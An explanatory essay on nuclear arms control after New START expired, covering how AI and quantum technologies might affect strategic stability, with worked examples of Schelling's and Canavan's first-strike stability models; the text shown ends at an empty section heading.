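# Limits on AI, quantum and other new technologies in nuclear arms control

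## Nuclear stability and arms control after New START

In nuclear arms control, states with nuclear weapons agree to limit those weapons, or how they handle them, to make nuclear war less likely. The best-known agreements are treaties between Washington and Moscow that limited the number of missiles, bombers and, later, warheads. The last of these, New START, expired in February 2026. Meanwhile, nuclear-armed states have been bringing artificial intelligence into their armed forces and studying quantum technologies. These technologies could make it easier to find an opponent's weapons, break into its command networks or read its coded messages, and limits on warhead numbers don't cover them. This raises the question of whether states could also agree to limit how they adopt a technology.

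### What makes a nuclear balance stable

A nuclear-armed state deters attack by being able to retaliate. Its second-strike force consists of the weapons that would survive an enemy's first strike and could still be used to retaliate. The standard example is a ballistic missile submarine on patrol, which is very hard to find in the deep ocean. An attacker who destroyed every silo and airfield on land would still face the submarine's missiles. Road-mobile missiles, which are carried on trucks, serve the same purpose. Every nuclear-armed state has road-mobile missiles, missile submarines or both, according to Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*.

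Counterforce is attack on an enemy's nuclear forces and their command system, rather than on its cities or industry. It includes both a nuclear warhead aimed at a missile silo and a conventional cruise missile aimed at a mobile launcher. The command system, known as nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), consists of the people, sensors, networks and procedures that warn of attack and carry launch orders. It includes early-warning satellites, radars, command posts and the radio links to submarines. NC3 is a target in its own right because a state that loses it may be unable to fire its surviving missiles.

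Strategic stability exists when nuclear rivals have little incentive to strike first in a crisis (crisis stability) or to race to build up their forces (arms-race stability).

Crisis stability concerns the temptation to strike first. The economist Thomas Schelling set out the theory in 1960. If a first strike could destroy much of the other side's arsenal, each government in a severe crisis has reason to fear that the other will strike, and that fear is itself a reason to go first. Schelling called this the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". Even well short of war, fear of attack can lead a government to put its nuclear forces on alert. The Chinese defence minister Lin Biao did so in October 1969, during a border conflict with the Soviet Union, because he believed a Soviet nuclear attack was imminent. Such an alert can protect weapons by dispersing them, but it may look to the other side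 like preparation for a launch, and it raises the chance of an accidental or unauthorised one.

Arms-race stability concerns how strongly states are tempted to build more weapons. Early in 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the United States had examined a first-strike plan the previous summer. Worry about the survival of his forces appears to have helped persuade him to send missiles to Cuba and to authorise a large build-up of long-range weapons at home.

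Acton treats both parts as one phenomenon on different timescales. A government that fears for its weapons can use them within minutes, raise their alert level within hours, redeploy them within months or build more of them over years. He defines a relationship as stable if neither party "has or perceives" an incentive to change its posture for fear that the other might use nuclear weapons first. Perception matters a great deal for new technology, because a government that suspects that its rival has found a way to track its submarines may start building more weapons long before anyone has shown that the method works.

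During the Cold War, analysts focused mostly on first-strike stability, the part of strategic stability that depends on the forces themselves. They could quantify missile accuracy and silo hardness, and they built mathematical models of a nuclear exchange to work out whether either side would do better by attacking or by waiting. One such measure, the stability index, divides the cost of striking first by the cost of striking second. Panic, bad advice and misread signals were much harder to quantify. Critics have long objected that wars start for political reasons, not because of the properties of missiles. Acton grants this but argues that when relations have broken down, for whatever reason, it is still better that nobody feels pressed to fire first.

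### What New START limited, and how it ended

Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in April 2010, and it entered into force in February 2011. It set three ceilings for each side, which the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) lays out in detail:

- 1,550 deployed warheads;
- 700 deployed long-range missiles, launched from land or submarines, and heavy bombers;
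- 800 launchers and heavy bombers in all, deployed or not.

New START's counting rules left out many nuclear weapons. Each warhead on a deployed missile counted as one, but each heavy bomber also counted as one warhead, however many weapons it could carry. Warheads in storage did not count, nor did shorter-range "tactical" weapons, of which Russia has more than the United States. The treaty also did not limit existing or planned American missile defences.

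Under New START, the two governments exchanged data on the numbers, types and locations of their weapons, notified each other of changes, and monitored each other with satellites and other "national technical means". Inspectors checked the declarations on site up to 18 times a year, according to NTI's *New START Fact Sheet* (2021). The earlier START treaty of 1991 had assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of launcher, which gave an upper bound rather than a true count. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that under New START each side instead listed the number of warheads on individual missiles, and the other could choose one missile at short notice and check its number.

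Washington accused Moscow of refusing to admit inspectors, and on 21 February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. For its last three years, the treaty still limited both sides' forces, but neither side could send inspectors to verify the limits.

In September 2025 Putin proposed that both countries informally keep to New START's central limits for one year after the treaty expired. President Donald Trump at first called this a "good idea". *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that no formal American reply followed and that the treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026 with no successor. Hours later, Trump rejected the proposal in a social media post. He called New START "badly negotiated", said that it was "being grossly violated", and asked for a "new, improved,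 and modernized Treaty", according to *Trump says new nuclear treaty needed to replace New START* (Sasipornkarn, 2026). Axios reported at the time that negotiators in Abu Dhabi had discussed a six-month informal understanding. The Kremlin confirmed those discussions, but American officials did not.

On 11 February the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the old New START ceilings for as long as the United States did. Neither country is legally bound to do so. Both could exceed the warhead ceiling fairly quickly by loading stored warheads onto missiles they already have. Rose Gottemoeller, the treaty's chief American negotiator, warned the Senate that Russia could pull ahead in a race to do so.

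The American case for letting the limits expire rested largely on the weapons they did not cover. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that a future agreement had to cover all Russian nuclear weapons, including tactical ones, and address what he called the "breakout growth" of China's stockpile.

### Three large arsenals

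China never belonged to New START or its predecessors. For decades it kept a small arsenal and disclosed little about it. Immediately after its first nuclear test in 1964, it pledged never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, a policy known as no first use. Its forces are now growing fast. Perry World House (2026), a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that China fired a missile into the Pacific in July 2026, only its third such test and its second in two years.

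The reasons for China's nuclear build-up are disputed. Jiang (2026), of Fudan University in Shanghai, writes in *What is nuclear order?* that China has long feared that a pre-emptive American strike could destroy its limited force, and that the United States has refused to promise not to target Chinese retaliatory weapons. American missile defences add to this fear because a small force has fewer missiles with which to get past them. If Jiang is right, the build-up is a textbook case of arms-race instability, and better American surveillance or interceptors would intensify it. But China regards secrecy as part of its deterrent, and that secrecy keeps outsiders from testing Jiang's explanation. Officials in Washington plan on the assumption that China's motives are more threatening.

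Beijing has traditionally held that the United States and Russia, which have by far the largest arsenals, must make deep cuts before China joins arms control. The day after New START expired, China's disarmament ambassador repeated that it would not take part in negotiations "at this stage". Chinese and American officials had last met on nuclear arms control in November 2023. China declined to continue those talks, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan.

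In May 2026, Presidents Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that criticised Washington for letting New START lapse and described Trump's planned system of ground- and space-based interceptors as a threat to global strategic stability, according to Gulf Today's *Xi and Putin condemn America's irresponsible n-policy at summit* (2026). In September, after receiving Xi in Washington, Trump called for arms control talks with Russia and China, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Trump calls for trilateral U.S.-Russia-China negotiations after Xi visit* (2026).

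The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) prints their joint text in full. The first three of its four points concern United Nations reform, petroleum products and the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the presidents reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons", but they set no limits, agenda or date.

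Much of this was old. The sentence about nuclear war goes back to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985. China, Russia and the United States had already endorsed it, together with France and Britain, in January 2022. That longer text, the White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022), also named a world without nuclear weapons as the ultimate goal. The same five countries have held a dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control, as Daryl Kimball points out in Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

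Xi's published remarks did not repeat China's demand that the two larger powers cut their arsenals first, as Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) observed. This is thin evidence that China's position has changed. On the morning of the meeting, Trump told Fox News that when he asks the Chinese to stop building, they ask whether he will give up 2,000 weapons in return. If his account is accurate, China still makes the same demand in private.

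Russian officials lowered expectations within a day. Deputy foreign minister Sergey Ryabkov said on 20 November there were no grounds to expect formal talks on nuclear arms control, either with Washington alone or among all three countries, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026). Five days later, Kremlin aide Yuri Ushakov said the three foreign ministries would keep working on the questions raised in Shenzhen and might return to nuclear risks, as Life.ru's *Ушаков* (2026) reported. No negotiations were under way at the start of December.

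Ryabkov added that it would be rash to treat stability as a matter of nuclear weapons alone, because new kinds of arms are appearing. Russia has made similar arguments for years, mainly about missile defence and precision conventional weapons. More technologies could now affect the nuclear balance.

### The technologies in question

Artificial intelligence (AI) covers computer systems that do work that once required human judgement, such as recognising a vehicle in an image, weighing options or writing software. Most current systems learn from large amounts of data instead of following a programmer's rules. AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and Perry World House argues that its military effects depend more on how organisations use it than on what any one model can do. According to Jiang, better sensing through AI can reduce miscalculation but can also help an attacker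 find concealed weapons.

A quantum computer stores information in quantum states, which can combine 0 and 1 in ways that an ordinary computer's bits cannot. This makes it far faster at solving only certain problems. Much of the encryption now in use relies on one of those problems being hard to solve, so a large enough quantum computer could read messages that their senders believed secure.

Quantum sensors use the extreme sensitivity of atoms and other tiny systems to their surroundings to measure magnetic fields, gravity, motion or time. A very good magnetic sensor might help a navy detect a submarine. A very good motion sensor might help a submarine hold its course without surfacing or using satellite signals, which would make it harder to detect. Quantum sensing is a dual-use technology with civilian as well as military uses, and its military uses can either stabilize or upset the nuclear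 balance.

Three related tools belong with these because AI or quantum devices could make them stronger:

- Cyber operations are intrusions into computer networks to steal, alter or disable what is there. Jiang describes an American approach known as "left of launch", which aims to disrupt an opponent's missiles before they leave the ground, partly by such means.
- Persistent surveillance is near-continuous watching by satellites, drones, radars or undersea sensors. It threatens mobile missiles in particular, because a launcher that relies on moving between one satellite pass and the next loses its protection when the gaps close.
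- Missile defence uses radars and interceptors to destroy missiles in flight. A system too small to stop a full attack might still cope with the few missiles left to a country that has just suffered a first strike, which is why Russia and China object to American plans such as the "Golden Dome" that Trump announced in 2025.

### Limits on numbers, types, uses and conduct

Agreements can restrain military power in four ways, including limits on the number of weapons and bans on whole types. New START capped the number of warheads. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which ended in 2019, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

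A limit on uses lets states keep something but bars them from using it for a particular purpose. New START contained a small limit of this kind, which let both sides keep their missile launchers but not convert them to fire missile-defence interceptors. Washington gave up little by agreeing, since it had no plans to convert any. The American and Chinese statements that humans should control decisions on nuclear use are also of this kind. Limits on conduct govern how forces behave, whatever they consist of. Examples are China's no-first-use pledge and the five powers' assurance in 2022 that they do not target their nuclear weapons at each other. Many confidence-building measures also address conduct. These are voluntary steps, such as hotlines and launch notifications, that reduce misunderstanding without limiting forces.

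Limits on numbers and types suit objects that a satellite can photograph or an inspector can count, but they fit software badly. A program has no fixed quantity, and a ban on AI or quantum sensors as a type would also cover those used by hospitals, banks and mining companies. States could instead limit uses and conduct through restraint on adoption, an agreed or declared limit on putting a technology to a given military use that leaves research and civilian products free. A state might own an excellent system for tracking submarines and promise not to use it against a rival's second-strike force, or build capable AI and keep it out of certain parts of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Could nuclear-armed states accept such limits, and could they trust one another to keep them?

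Perry World House considers the common doubt that technology moves too fast for diplomats overstated, because the pace that matters is how quickly armed forces can absorb a technology. They do so slowly enough that an agreement made now would cover capabilities that will still be in flux for years. This argument is good where a new tool requires new doctrine, training and equipment, but weaker where the change is better software in an existing satellite network or warning centre.

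## How first-strike stability is calculated

Whether limiting a technology would make nuclear war less likely depends partly on whether the technology gives either side more reason to strike first. Analysts have tried to quantify this incentive since the late 1950s. The idea comes from Schelling's theory of reciprocal fear, and most of the calculations come from RAND, an American research institute that worked closely with the Air Force, and Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory.

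### Reciprocal fear

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, pictured a householder and a burglar who meet with guns drawn. Both would rather the burglar left, but each may shoot because he fears the other is about to shoot. Schelling asked whether rational players could reach that decision by calculation.

The version in Schelling's book, *Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1980), assigns a payoff to each outcome. Peace is worth 1 to each player. If both attack at once, each gets 0. If one surprises the other, the attacker gets h and the surprised player gets −h. As long as h is below 1, neither player wants war for its own sake. He then adds a probability P that the other player attacks anyway, through accident, irrationality or an unnoticed preference for war.

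If we leave aside the player's own chance of such a lapse, waiting yields 1 with probability 1 − P and −h with probability P. Attacking yields h with probability 1 − P and 0 with probability P, so it is better once P exceeds 1 − h. In Schelling's example h is 0.5, so a player needs to think the other side is more likely than not to attack before striking. If h were 0.9, a chance just over one in ten would be enough.

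In this model the players' fears don't build on each other, although Schelling had expected them to. If P is below the threshold for both players, each can see that the other has no reason to attack, so neither does. If P is above the threshold for either player, both attack. Schelling produced a gradual spiral by letting people act from nervousness, so that each player's fear made the other more afraid and more likely to shoot. Later in the chapter he also produced one with calculating players, who rely on imperfect warning systems and adjust to each other's likelihood of attack.

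In a footnote to the chapter, Schelling considers an attack that achieves surprise only with probability Q. The threshold then becomes 1 − Qh, so a lower Q makes peace safer. A player can therefore benefit from reducing his own capacity for surprise, provided the other side can see him do it, or even from paying to improve his opponent's alarm system. Schelling compares this to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

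Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, traces the idea of stability to Schelling's training in Keynesian economics, where he had modelled how a national economy settles after a shock. By Wilson's account, Schelling knew little about the protection of nuclear forces when he wrote the paper. Other strategists, especially RAND's Albert Wohlstetter, used his concept to justify plans they had drawn up years earlier for protecting bombers and missiles. The calculations that followed dealt mainly with those forces and left out the nervousness.

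### From fear to a ratio of costs

*Stability*, an American paper from October 1958, was an early attempt to measure first-strike stability. It used a mathematical model of missile attack and retaliation to judge arms control proposals for inspections to guard against surprise attack.

The best-known method comes from *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988), which compares the cost to each superpower of striking first with the potential cost of waiting and being struck. The stability index is the ratio of the first cost to the second. An index of 1 means that striking first brings no advantage, and lower values mean a stronger temptation to strike first.

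Multiplying the two sides' ratios gives a combined index, which reflects the fact that either side could strike first in a crisis. If one side's ratio is 0.9 and the other's is 0.5, the index is 0.45. It is low because the second side is strongly tempted to strike first and the first side has reason to know this.

### Canavan's model, step by step

Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos published a version small enough to work by hand. Canavan (1997), in *Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces*, takes two equal sides that own only vulnerable missiles, with no submarines at sea. Each side has M missiles carrying m warheads apiece. The attacker aims a fraction f of the warheads at enemy missiles and the rest at "value targets", meaning other things the enemy would hate to lose, such as ports and airfields. The first strike on value targets is therefore

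F = (1 − f)mM.

Since the two sides have equal numbers of missiles, each enemy missile faces fm warheads on average. Each of these warheads destroys its target with probability p, so a missile survives them all with probability (1 − p)^(fm). The victim's surviving warheads make up the second strike:

S = mM(1 − p)^(fm).

The victim fires all of them at value targets, because Canavan gives unused missiles no worth.

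The next step turns warheads into costs. Let 1/k be the number of value targets on each side. A side that absorbs X warheads suffers damage of 1 − e^(−kX), which is close to 0 for a few warheads and approaches 1 as they multiply. The curve flattens because later warheads fall on less valuable targets or on ruins. Each side also wants to hurt the other, and falling short of that aim counts as a cost of e^(−kX), where X is now the number of warheads it delivers. The constant L is the weight on this second aim. With L = 0 a government cares only about the damage it suffers, and with L = 1 it cares equally about the damage it inflicts. The costs of striking first and second are

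C1 = [1 − e^(−kS) + L·e^(−kF)] / (1 + L)

C2 = [1 − e^(−kF) + L·e^(−kS)] / (1 + L)

and the stability index is I = C1/C2.

Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and 1,000 value targets, p is 0.6 and L is 0.5. The table compares missiles carrying three warheads with missiles carrying one. The shares of warheads aimed at missiles are close to those Canavan found best for the attacker.

| | Three warheads per missile | One warhead per missile |
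|---|---|---|
| Share aimed at missiles (f) | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| First strike on value targets (F) | 900 | 750 |
| Surviving second strike (S) | 438 | 795 |
| Cost of striking first (C1) | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Cost of striking second (C2) | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Stability index (I) | 0.61 | 1.04 |

Going first cuts a side's cost by nearly two fifths when each missile carries three warheads, but brings no gain when each carries one. The survival formula is only approximate when fewer than one warhead is aimed at each missile. A direct count, in which 250 warheads destroy 150 missiles and leave 850, raises the second index to 1.09.

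The choice of L hardly matters in the three-warhead case. Subtracting C2 from C1 leaves e^(−kF) − e^(−kS), which does not contain L, and changing L from 0 to 1 moves the index only from 0.60 to 0.61. The kill probability, p, matters far more. By Canavan's own formulas, with f held at 0.7, raising p to 0.8 cuts the number of surviving warheads from 438 to about 100 and lowers the index to 0.29, although he describes the index as only mildly sensitive to p between 0.6 and 0.8.

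The attacker's choice of f also depends on his assumed motive. A companion Los Alamos note, *Optimization of stability index versus first strike cost*, considers an attacker who chooses targets to maximise the index rather than minimise his own cost. This could raise the index by about 15%, but with a similar increase in the damage he suffers. According to the note, there is no apparent reason for someone who had already decided to strike to do this.

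### Why multiple warheads looked dangerous

The two columns differ because of how many warheads the attacker destroys for each one he uses. In the three-warhead case, he uses 2,100 warheads against missiles and destroys about 2,560, because destroying one missile can eliminate up to three warheads. He has 900 left for other targets, and the victim has 438. When both sides start with equal forces, the index falls below 1 exactly when an attacker destroys more warheads than he uses. He cannot do this against single-warhead missiles, because destroying each one takes at least one warhead. The result holds for any values of L and k.

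This is why arms controllers thought limits on multiple warheads were stabilising. In 1993 the United States and Russia signed START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles, but the treaty never entered into force.

By the same arithmetic, fewer weapons need not mean more stability. A side with 3,000 warheads could get down to 1,000 by taking two warheads off each missile, which gives an index of 1.04. If it instead scrapped two thirds of its missiles and left three warheads on each of the others, with f still at 0.7, the index would be 0.73. Kent and colleagues had already reached this conclusion for the actual American and Soviet forces. They found no undue instability in 1988, but warned that cutting numbers alone would do little good and might do harm, because the types of weapon and how they were based mattered more. They wanted reductions to come with better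 protection for the remaining missiles.

Real arsenals also include weapons that an attacker cannot find. *Analysis of Decisions in Multilateral Engagements* (Canavan, 2001) adds N survivable missiles with n warheads each, which contribute nN warheads to the second strike however effective the attack is. In the paper's example, each side has 500 vulnerable missiles and 250 survivable ones with two warheads each. Even with these survivable missiles, the index falls to about 0.6 when the vulnerable missiles carry three warheads each, partly because p is set at 0.8. Multiplying the two sides' indices gives about 0.4.

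The result then depends on whether the weapons counted as survivable really are. Schramm's revision of the index, from around 2018, has a term for "strategic surprise", in which forces that a government had counted as safe become vulnerable. In Canavan's notation, such a surprise moves missiles from N to M even though nobody has built or dismantled any.

### A low index is not a forecast of war

Schramm warned against reading an index as a probability of war. The index compares two ways of entering a war, and a government usually has the option of staying out, so an index of 0.61 does not mean that war is 39% likely.

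Canavan's later paper adds the option of not fighting. A side that never fights suffers no damage but also inflicts none, and the paper assigns a penalty of L/(1 + L) for that unmet aim. In the three-warhead example, this penalty is 0.33, compared with 0.37 for striking first, so peace is still the better choice despite the low index. But if striking first would forestall an enemy attack, it becomes the better choice once a government puts the chance of that attack above about 14%. This is Schelling's threshold, calculated here from missile forces. With one warhead per missile there is no threshold, because striking first carries a larger penalty than being struck.

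Uncertainty about who would strike first can also restrain both sides. In one of Canavan's examples, striking first has a cost of 0.33, striking second 0.74 and doing nothing 0.38. A side certain of striking first would gain slightly from war. An unsure side must average the costs of striking first and second, weighted by their likelihood, and it gains only if it is more than 88% confident of striking first. But this restraint applies to the decision to enter a confrontation. Once a government believes that its opponent is about to strike, it faces a choice between 0.33 and 0.74. It may misjudge when an attack is imminent, because it can observe neither the opponent's costs nor its aims.

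### Defences and additional powers

Missile defences tend to improve the outcome of striking first more than the outcome of striking second, because they are more effective against a weakened retaliation than against a full attack. *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* (Kent and Thaler, 1990) found that nationwide defences on either side would generally erode stability between the superpowers. Some level of defence might stop an accidental launch or an attack by a third country while leaving superpower retaliation intact, but the first phase of the American defences then planned seemed to exceed that level.

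Counting more countries can reverse this result. Best and Bracken (1995), in *First-Strike Stability in a Multipolar World*, measured the incentives of all the major nuclear powers in every possible coalition. Small and medium-sized American and Russian defences usually reduced stability when the model contained only those two countries, but increased it when the others were included. The defences raised the incentive to strike first for the United States and Russia, but lowered it by more in total for the other countries. Adding the incentives together can mislead, because lower incentives among several smaller nuclear powers offset higher ones between the two largest, where a war would do the most damage.

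Canavan's three-sided case is less reassuring for a small nuclear power. A strong state can deliver a large first strike on a weak one with a fraction of its forces, while the weak state can respond only feebly even if it uses all of its own. This gives the strong state an incentive to strike when it is able to, and the weak state an incentive to pre-empt if forced to. These incentives balance each other at intermediate force levels, but the strong state's incentive grows when the weak state's arsenal is very small. By this reasoning, a state in China's former position has good reason to build more weapons, which is consistent with the Chinese fear of American pre-emption that Jiang describes.

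Pollack (2017) counts at least five nuclear rivalries, among them the United States with Russia, China and North Korea, and India with Pakistan and China. He thinks analysts can still model them as parallel pairs, but the United States and India each belong to more than one pair. An American interceptor built to defend against North Korea also changes the calculation for Russia and China. Some non-nuclear states complicate the calculation further. South Korea, for example, has been developing conventional missiles and sensors to destroy North Korean nuclear missiles before launch.

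### What the numbers rest on

Canavan calls his cost formulas plausible but "not unique", and writes that a more detailed version would need knowledge of preferences and priorities that nobody has. The results depend heavily on the assumed number of value targets. With 1,000 targets, a hundred warheads landing on a country count as less than a tenth of the worst possible damage, though few governments would see a hundred nuclear explosions on their territory that way. At p = 0.8, the three-warhead example even gives an unprovoked first strike a lower cost than peace (0.20 against 0.33), since so little retaliation gets through. If 1/k is 100 instead of 1,000, the base-case index rises from 0.61 to 0.98 with the same missiles on both sides, because striking first and striking second are now both ruinous.

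Canavan finds that with 100 missiles a side, the three-warhead and one-warhead forces have nearly the same index. But he keeps the list of 1,000 targets fixed, so neither strike does much damage relative to the list. If the list shrank in proportion to the arsenals, the costs would not change.

Analysts also disagree about which figure to calculate. Canavan describes three in use: the ratio C1/C2, the difference between the two costs, and C2 alone. The first two are the main American measures and generally agree. Some Russian analysts, and Western theorists of mutual assured destruction, have used C2 alone, and Canavan reports that its results conflict sharply with the others. The three-warhead example shows how this can happen. If neither side aimed at missiles, both costs would be 0.65 and the ratio would be 1, which is perfectly stable. Aiming 70% of warheads at missiles lowers the ratio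 to 0.61, but it also lowers C2 slightly, to 0.61. A government that looked only at the cost of being struck would see a small improvement, while one that looked at the ratio would see a serious deterioration. Canavan considers using C2 alone logically inconsistent in some important cases.

Another approach is to estimate whether enough weapons would survive a first strike, regardless of which side would gain by striking first. Chrzanowski (1991), in *Impact of a Reduced Nuclear Weapons Stockpile on Strategic Stability*, estimated that under the START treaty then being negotiated, about 2,500 American warheads would still reach their targets after a Soviet attack in bad conditions. He judged that sufficient because the 1,500 most valuable of some 6,000 Soviet targets held roughly half the total value. But whether that number is sufficient depends on how much damage is needed to deter an attack.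 A model published by the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, compares surviving forces with residual forces, and the accompanying analysis calls the Cold War standards of unacceptable damage purely speculative.

Chrzanowski, who worked with such models at the Livermore weapons laboratory, cautioned that they apply only to a narrow class of questions. Their results depend on how many forces are on alert and whether missiles are launched promptly after an attack. He valued the models more for making those assumptions explicit than for their results for particular forces.

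Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, doubted that leaders in a crisis would reason this way. He wrote short scenarios that led plausibly to a first strike and compared them with psychological research on error. Most of the scenarios involved desperation and fatalism, such as a belief that total war was inevitable and imminent, or that going first was the only chance of survival, however small. Frightened people might fix on the worst case, or on the best one if they were desperate for hope, while the index averages over both. Davis still wanted force vulnerability in the analysis, but thought it usually received too much weight. He also thought that experienced politicians are seldom overawed by technical military calculations, which offers some protection.

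A government may also want its opponent to fear war. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, points out that Schelling himself wrote a memorandum to this effect for President John F. Kennedy during the Berlin crisis of 1961. It proposed that any use of nuclear weapons should aim to raise the risk to the Soviet Union, with the destruction of targets incidental. Neither C1 nor C2 represents a leader who raises the danger on purpose. Gavin adds that Schelling and others relied on a simplistic history of surprise attacks and arms races. This objection concerns how often the temptation that the index measures has led to war. It doesn't affect the arithmetic of vulnerable missiles, which describes a danger that would be worst for the frightened leaders Davis had in mind.

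Washington and Moscow agreed in 1990 to define strategic stability in terms of removing incentives for a first strike, which is close to what the index measures. Russian policy has since moved towards a broader reading. PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) notes the near-traditional Russian demand that talks cover "all aspects and factors that influence strategic stability, without exception", and Russian official documents link stability even to information policy. Canavan's formulas include terms for missiles, warheads and kill probabilities, but not for information policy.

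## Why new technologies are hard to enter into the calculation

Canavan's formulas have no term for a sensor that finds hidden missiles or for a cyberattack that stops a launch order, though such terms are easy to add. According to *The Elusive Search for Strategic Stability* (2026), the superpowers very carefully examined how new capabilities would affect the nuclear balance during the Cold War. A model with the right terms would let analysts do the same for AI or quantum sensors, but the values of those terms are hard to choose.

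### Adding detection and command

In the base model, the attacker knows where every missile is. Suppose instead that both sides hide their missiles, and let d be the chance that an attacker locates any given one. A missile he fails to locate survives. One he does locate faces fm warheads, as before, and survives with probability (1 − p)^(fm). The surviving share of the force is therefore

(1 − d) + d(1 − p)^(fm)

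and multiplying this by mM gives the second strike, S. The cost formulas stay the same.

The table uses the earlier example, in which each side has 1,000 missiles with three warheads each, the attacker aims 70% of its warheads at missiles, and p is 0.8. When the attacker could see every missile (d = 1), the index was 0.29.

| | d = 0.25 | d = 0.75 | d = 0.95 | d = 0.75, unreliable command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
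| Surviving warheads | 2,276 | 827 | 247 | 827, or none usable |
| Cost of striking first (C1) | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Cost of striking second (C2) | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Stability index (I) | 1.71 | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.51 |

In the last column, the order to retaliate has only a 50% chance of getting through, and if it fails, no missiles are launched. Each cost is the average across those two outcomes. The index drops from 0.94 to 0.51 even though the attacker finds no more missiles than before.

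These figures are illustrations calculated from Canavan's formulas, not estimates for any real force. They assume the attacker's allocation stays fixed, which matters most when he can find few of the missiles. At d = 0.25 he still fires 2,100 warheads at missiles and wastes three quarters of them. If he fired only at the missiles he had found, still using 2.1 warheads for each, and sent the rest to value targets, the index would be 0.97 instead of 1.71. At d = 0.95 the same change lowers the index only from 0.43 to 0.39.

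### Why nobody can fix the values

Chyba (2020), in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, defines a new technology as one that no military has yet openly deployed on a significant scale, so most of its effects on stability are still to come. Trinkunas and Lin (2026) still use this definition in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*. By this definition, analysts have little or no record of performance from which to estimate d, p or the reliability of command. AI and quantum tools add further problems, some of which would remain even after years of use.

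AI can't be counted in units the way missiles and warheads can. Copying a program costs almost nothing, and the same program may be useless with poor images but excellent with good ones. The value of d depends jointly on satellites, software, terrain and how the enemy moves its launchers, so it can't be worked out from any one of them. Durkalec, Péczeli and Radzinsky (2022), in *Nuclear decision-making, complexity and emerging and disruptive technologies*, point out that armed forces will adopt several new technologies at once, while most studies examine them one at a time. Suppose better satellites and software together raise d from 0.25 to 0.75, though neither would achieve much alone. The index falls from 1.71 to 0.94, but there is no correct way to say how much of that fall is due to AI.

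Software can also improve without outsiders noticing. A country that wants a credible missile defence has to test it, and its rivals can watch the tests. Chyba contrasts this with cyber weapons and government-held advances in AI, which may stay unknown to an adversary until someone uses them, and perhaps even afterwards. In the example, an update that raised d from 0.75 to 0.95 would leave every missile, warhead and satellite count the same but cut surviving warheads from 827 to 247 and the index from 0.94 to 0.43. Chyba expects governments facing this uncertainty to assume the worst about each other's progress, and perhaps to adopt postures that make nuclear use easier.

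The enemy can also react. A country that fears surveillance from orbit can use tunnels and difficult terrain, flood its roads with decoys, or jam and hack the satellites. If each missile has one decoy that the attacker's software cannot tell from the real thing, the attacker's 2,100 warheads must cover twice as many objects, and at d = 0.95 the index is 0.82 instead of 0.43. Peacetime trials can't settle how good the decoys are, because each side has reason to save its best methods for a war. Weapons can also perform differently against an enemy that shoots back. Russia's Kinzhal, an air-launched hypersonic missile, got past rudimentary air defences in Ukraine but proved vulnerable to the American Patriot system, according to Krause, Peh and Warren in *Strategic Stability and Emerging Russian and Chinese Technologies*.

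The survival formula also treats the search for each missile as independent. That is a fair approximation if a thousand crews hide a thousand launchers in different ways, but a poor one if a single program analyses all the images, because a flaw or camouflage trick that defeats it once may defeat it everywhere. Suppose that d = 0.75 means three chances in four of finding every missile and one chance in four of finding none. The average detection rate is the same, but the index is 0.55 instead of 0.94. Independence matters less for command links. The 0.51 in the table applies if all the missiles lose their links together, and it would be 0.59 if each lost its link independently.

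Even the direction of a technology's effect can be unclear, because the same tool may expose one part of a nuclear force and protect another. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) gives the example of small satellites. Large numbers of them could help track mobile launchers, but they could also replace the few large satellites that now carry warnings and orders, which would make command harder to disable. Suppose that before a technology spreads, d is 0.25 and a retaliation order has an even chance of getting through. The index is then 0.75. If the technology raises d to 0.75 but makes the order certain to arrive, the index rises to 0.94, which means that striking first has become less attractive even though missiles are three times as easy to find.

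Finally, governments act on their beliefs about d, which may be far from the truth. If d is 0.25, the cost of being struck first is 0.43, but a government that wrongly believes its rival can find 95% of its missiles will put that cost at 0.66. It has good reason to disperse its missiles, prepare to launch them on warning of an attack or build more, even though its rival has gained no new capability. Chyba thinks a surveillance constellation could have this effect even if it worked badly, and even if its owner openly devoted it to other purposes, since the owner could change its mind. The symmetrical model uses a single d for both sides, but a realistic model would need to include what each side can do, what it thinks the other can do, and what it thinks the other believes.

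### Attempts to put numbers on it

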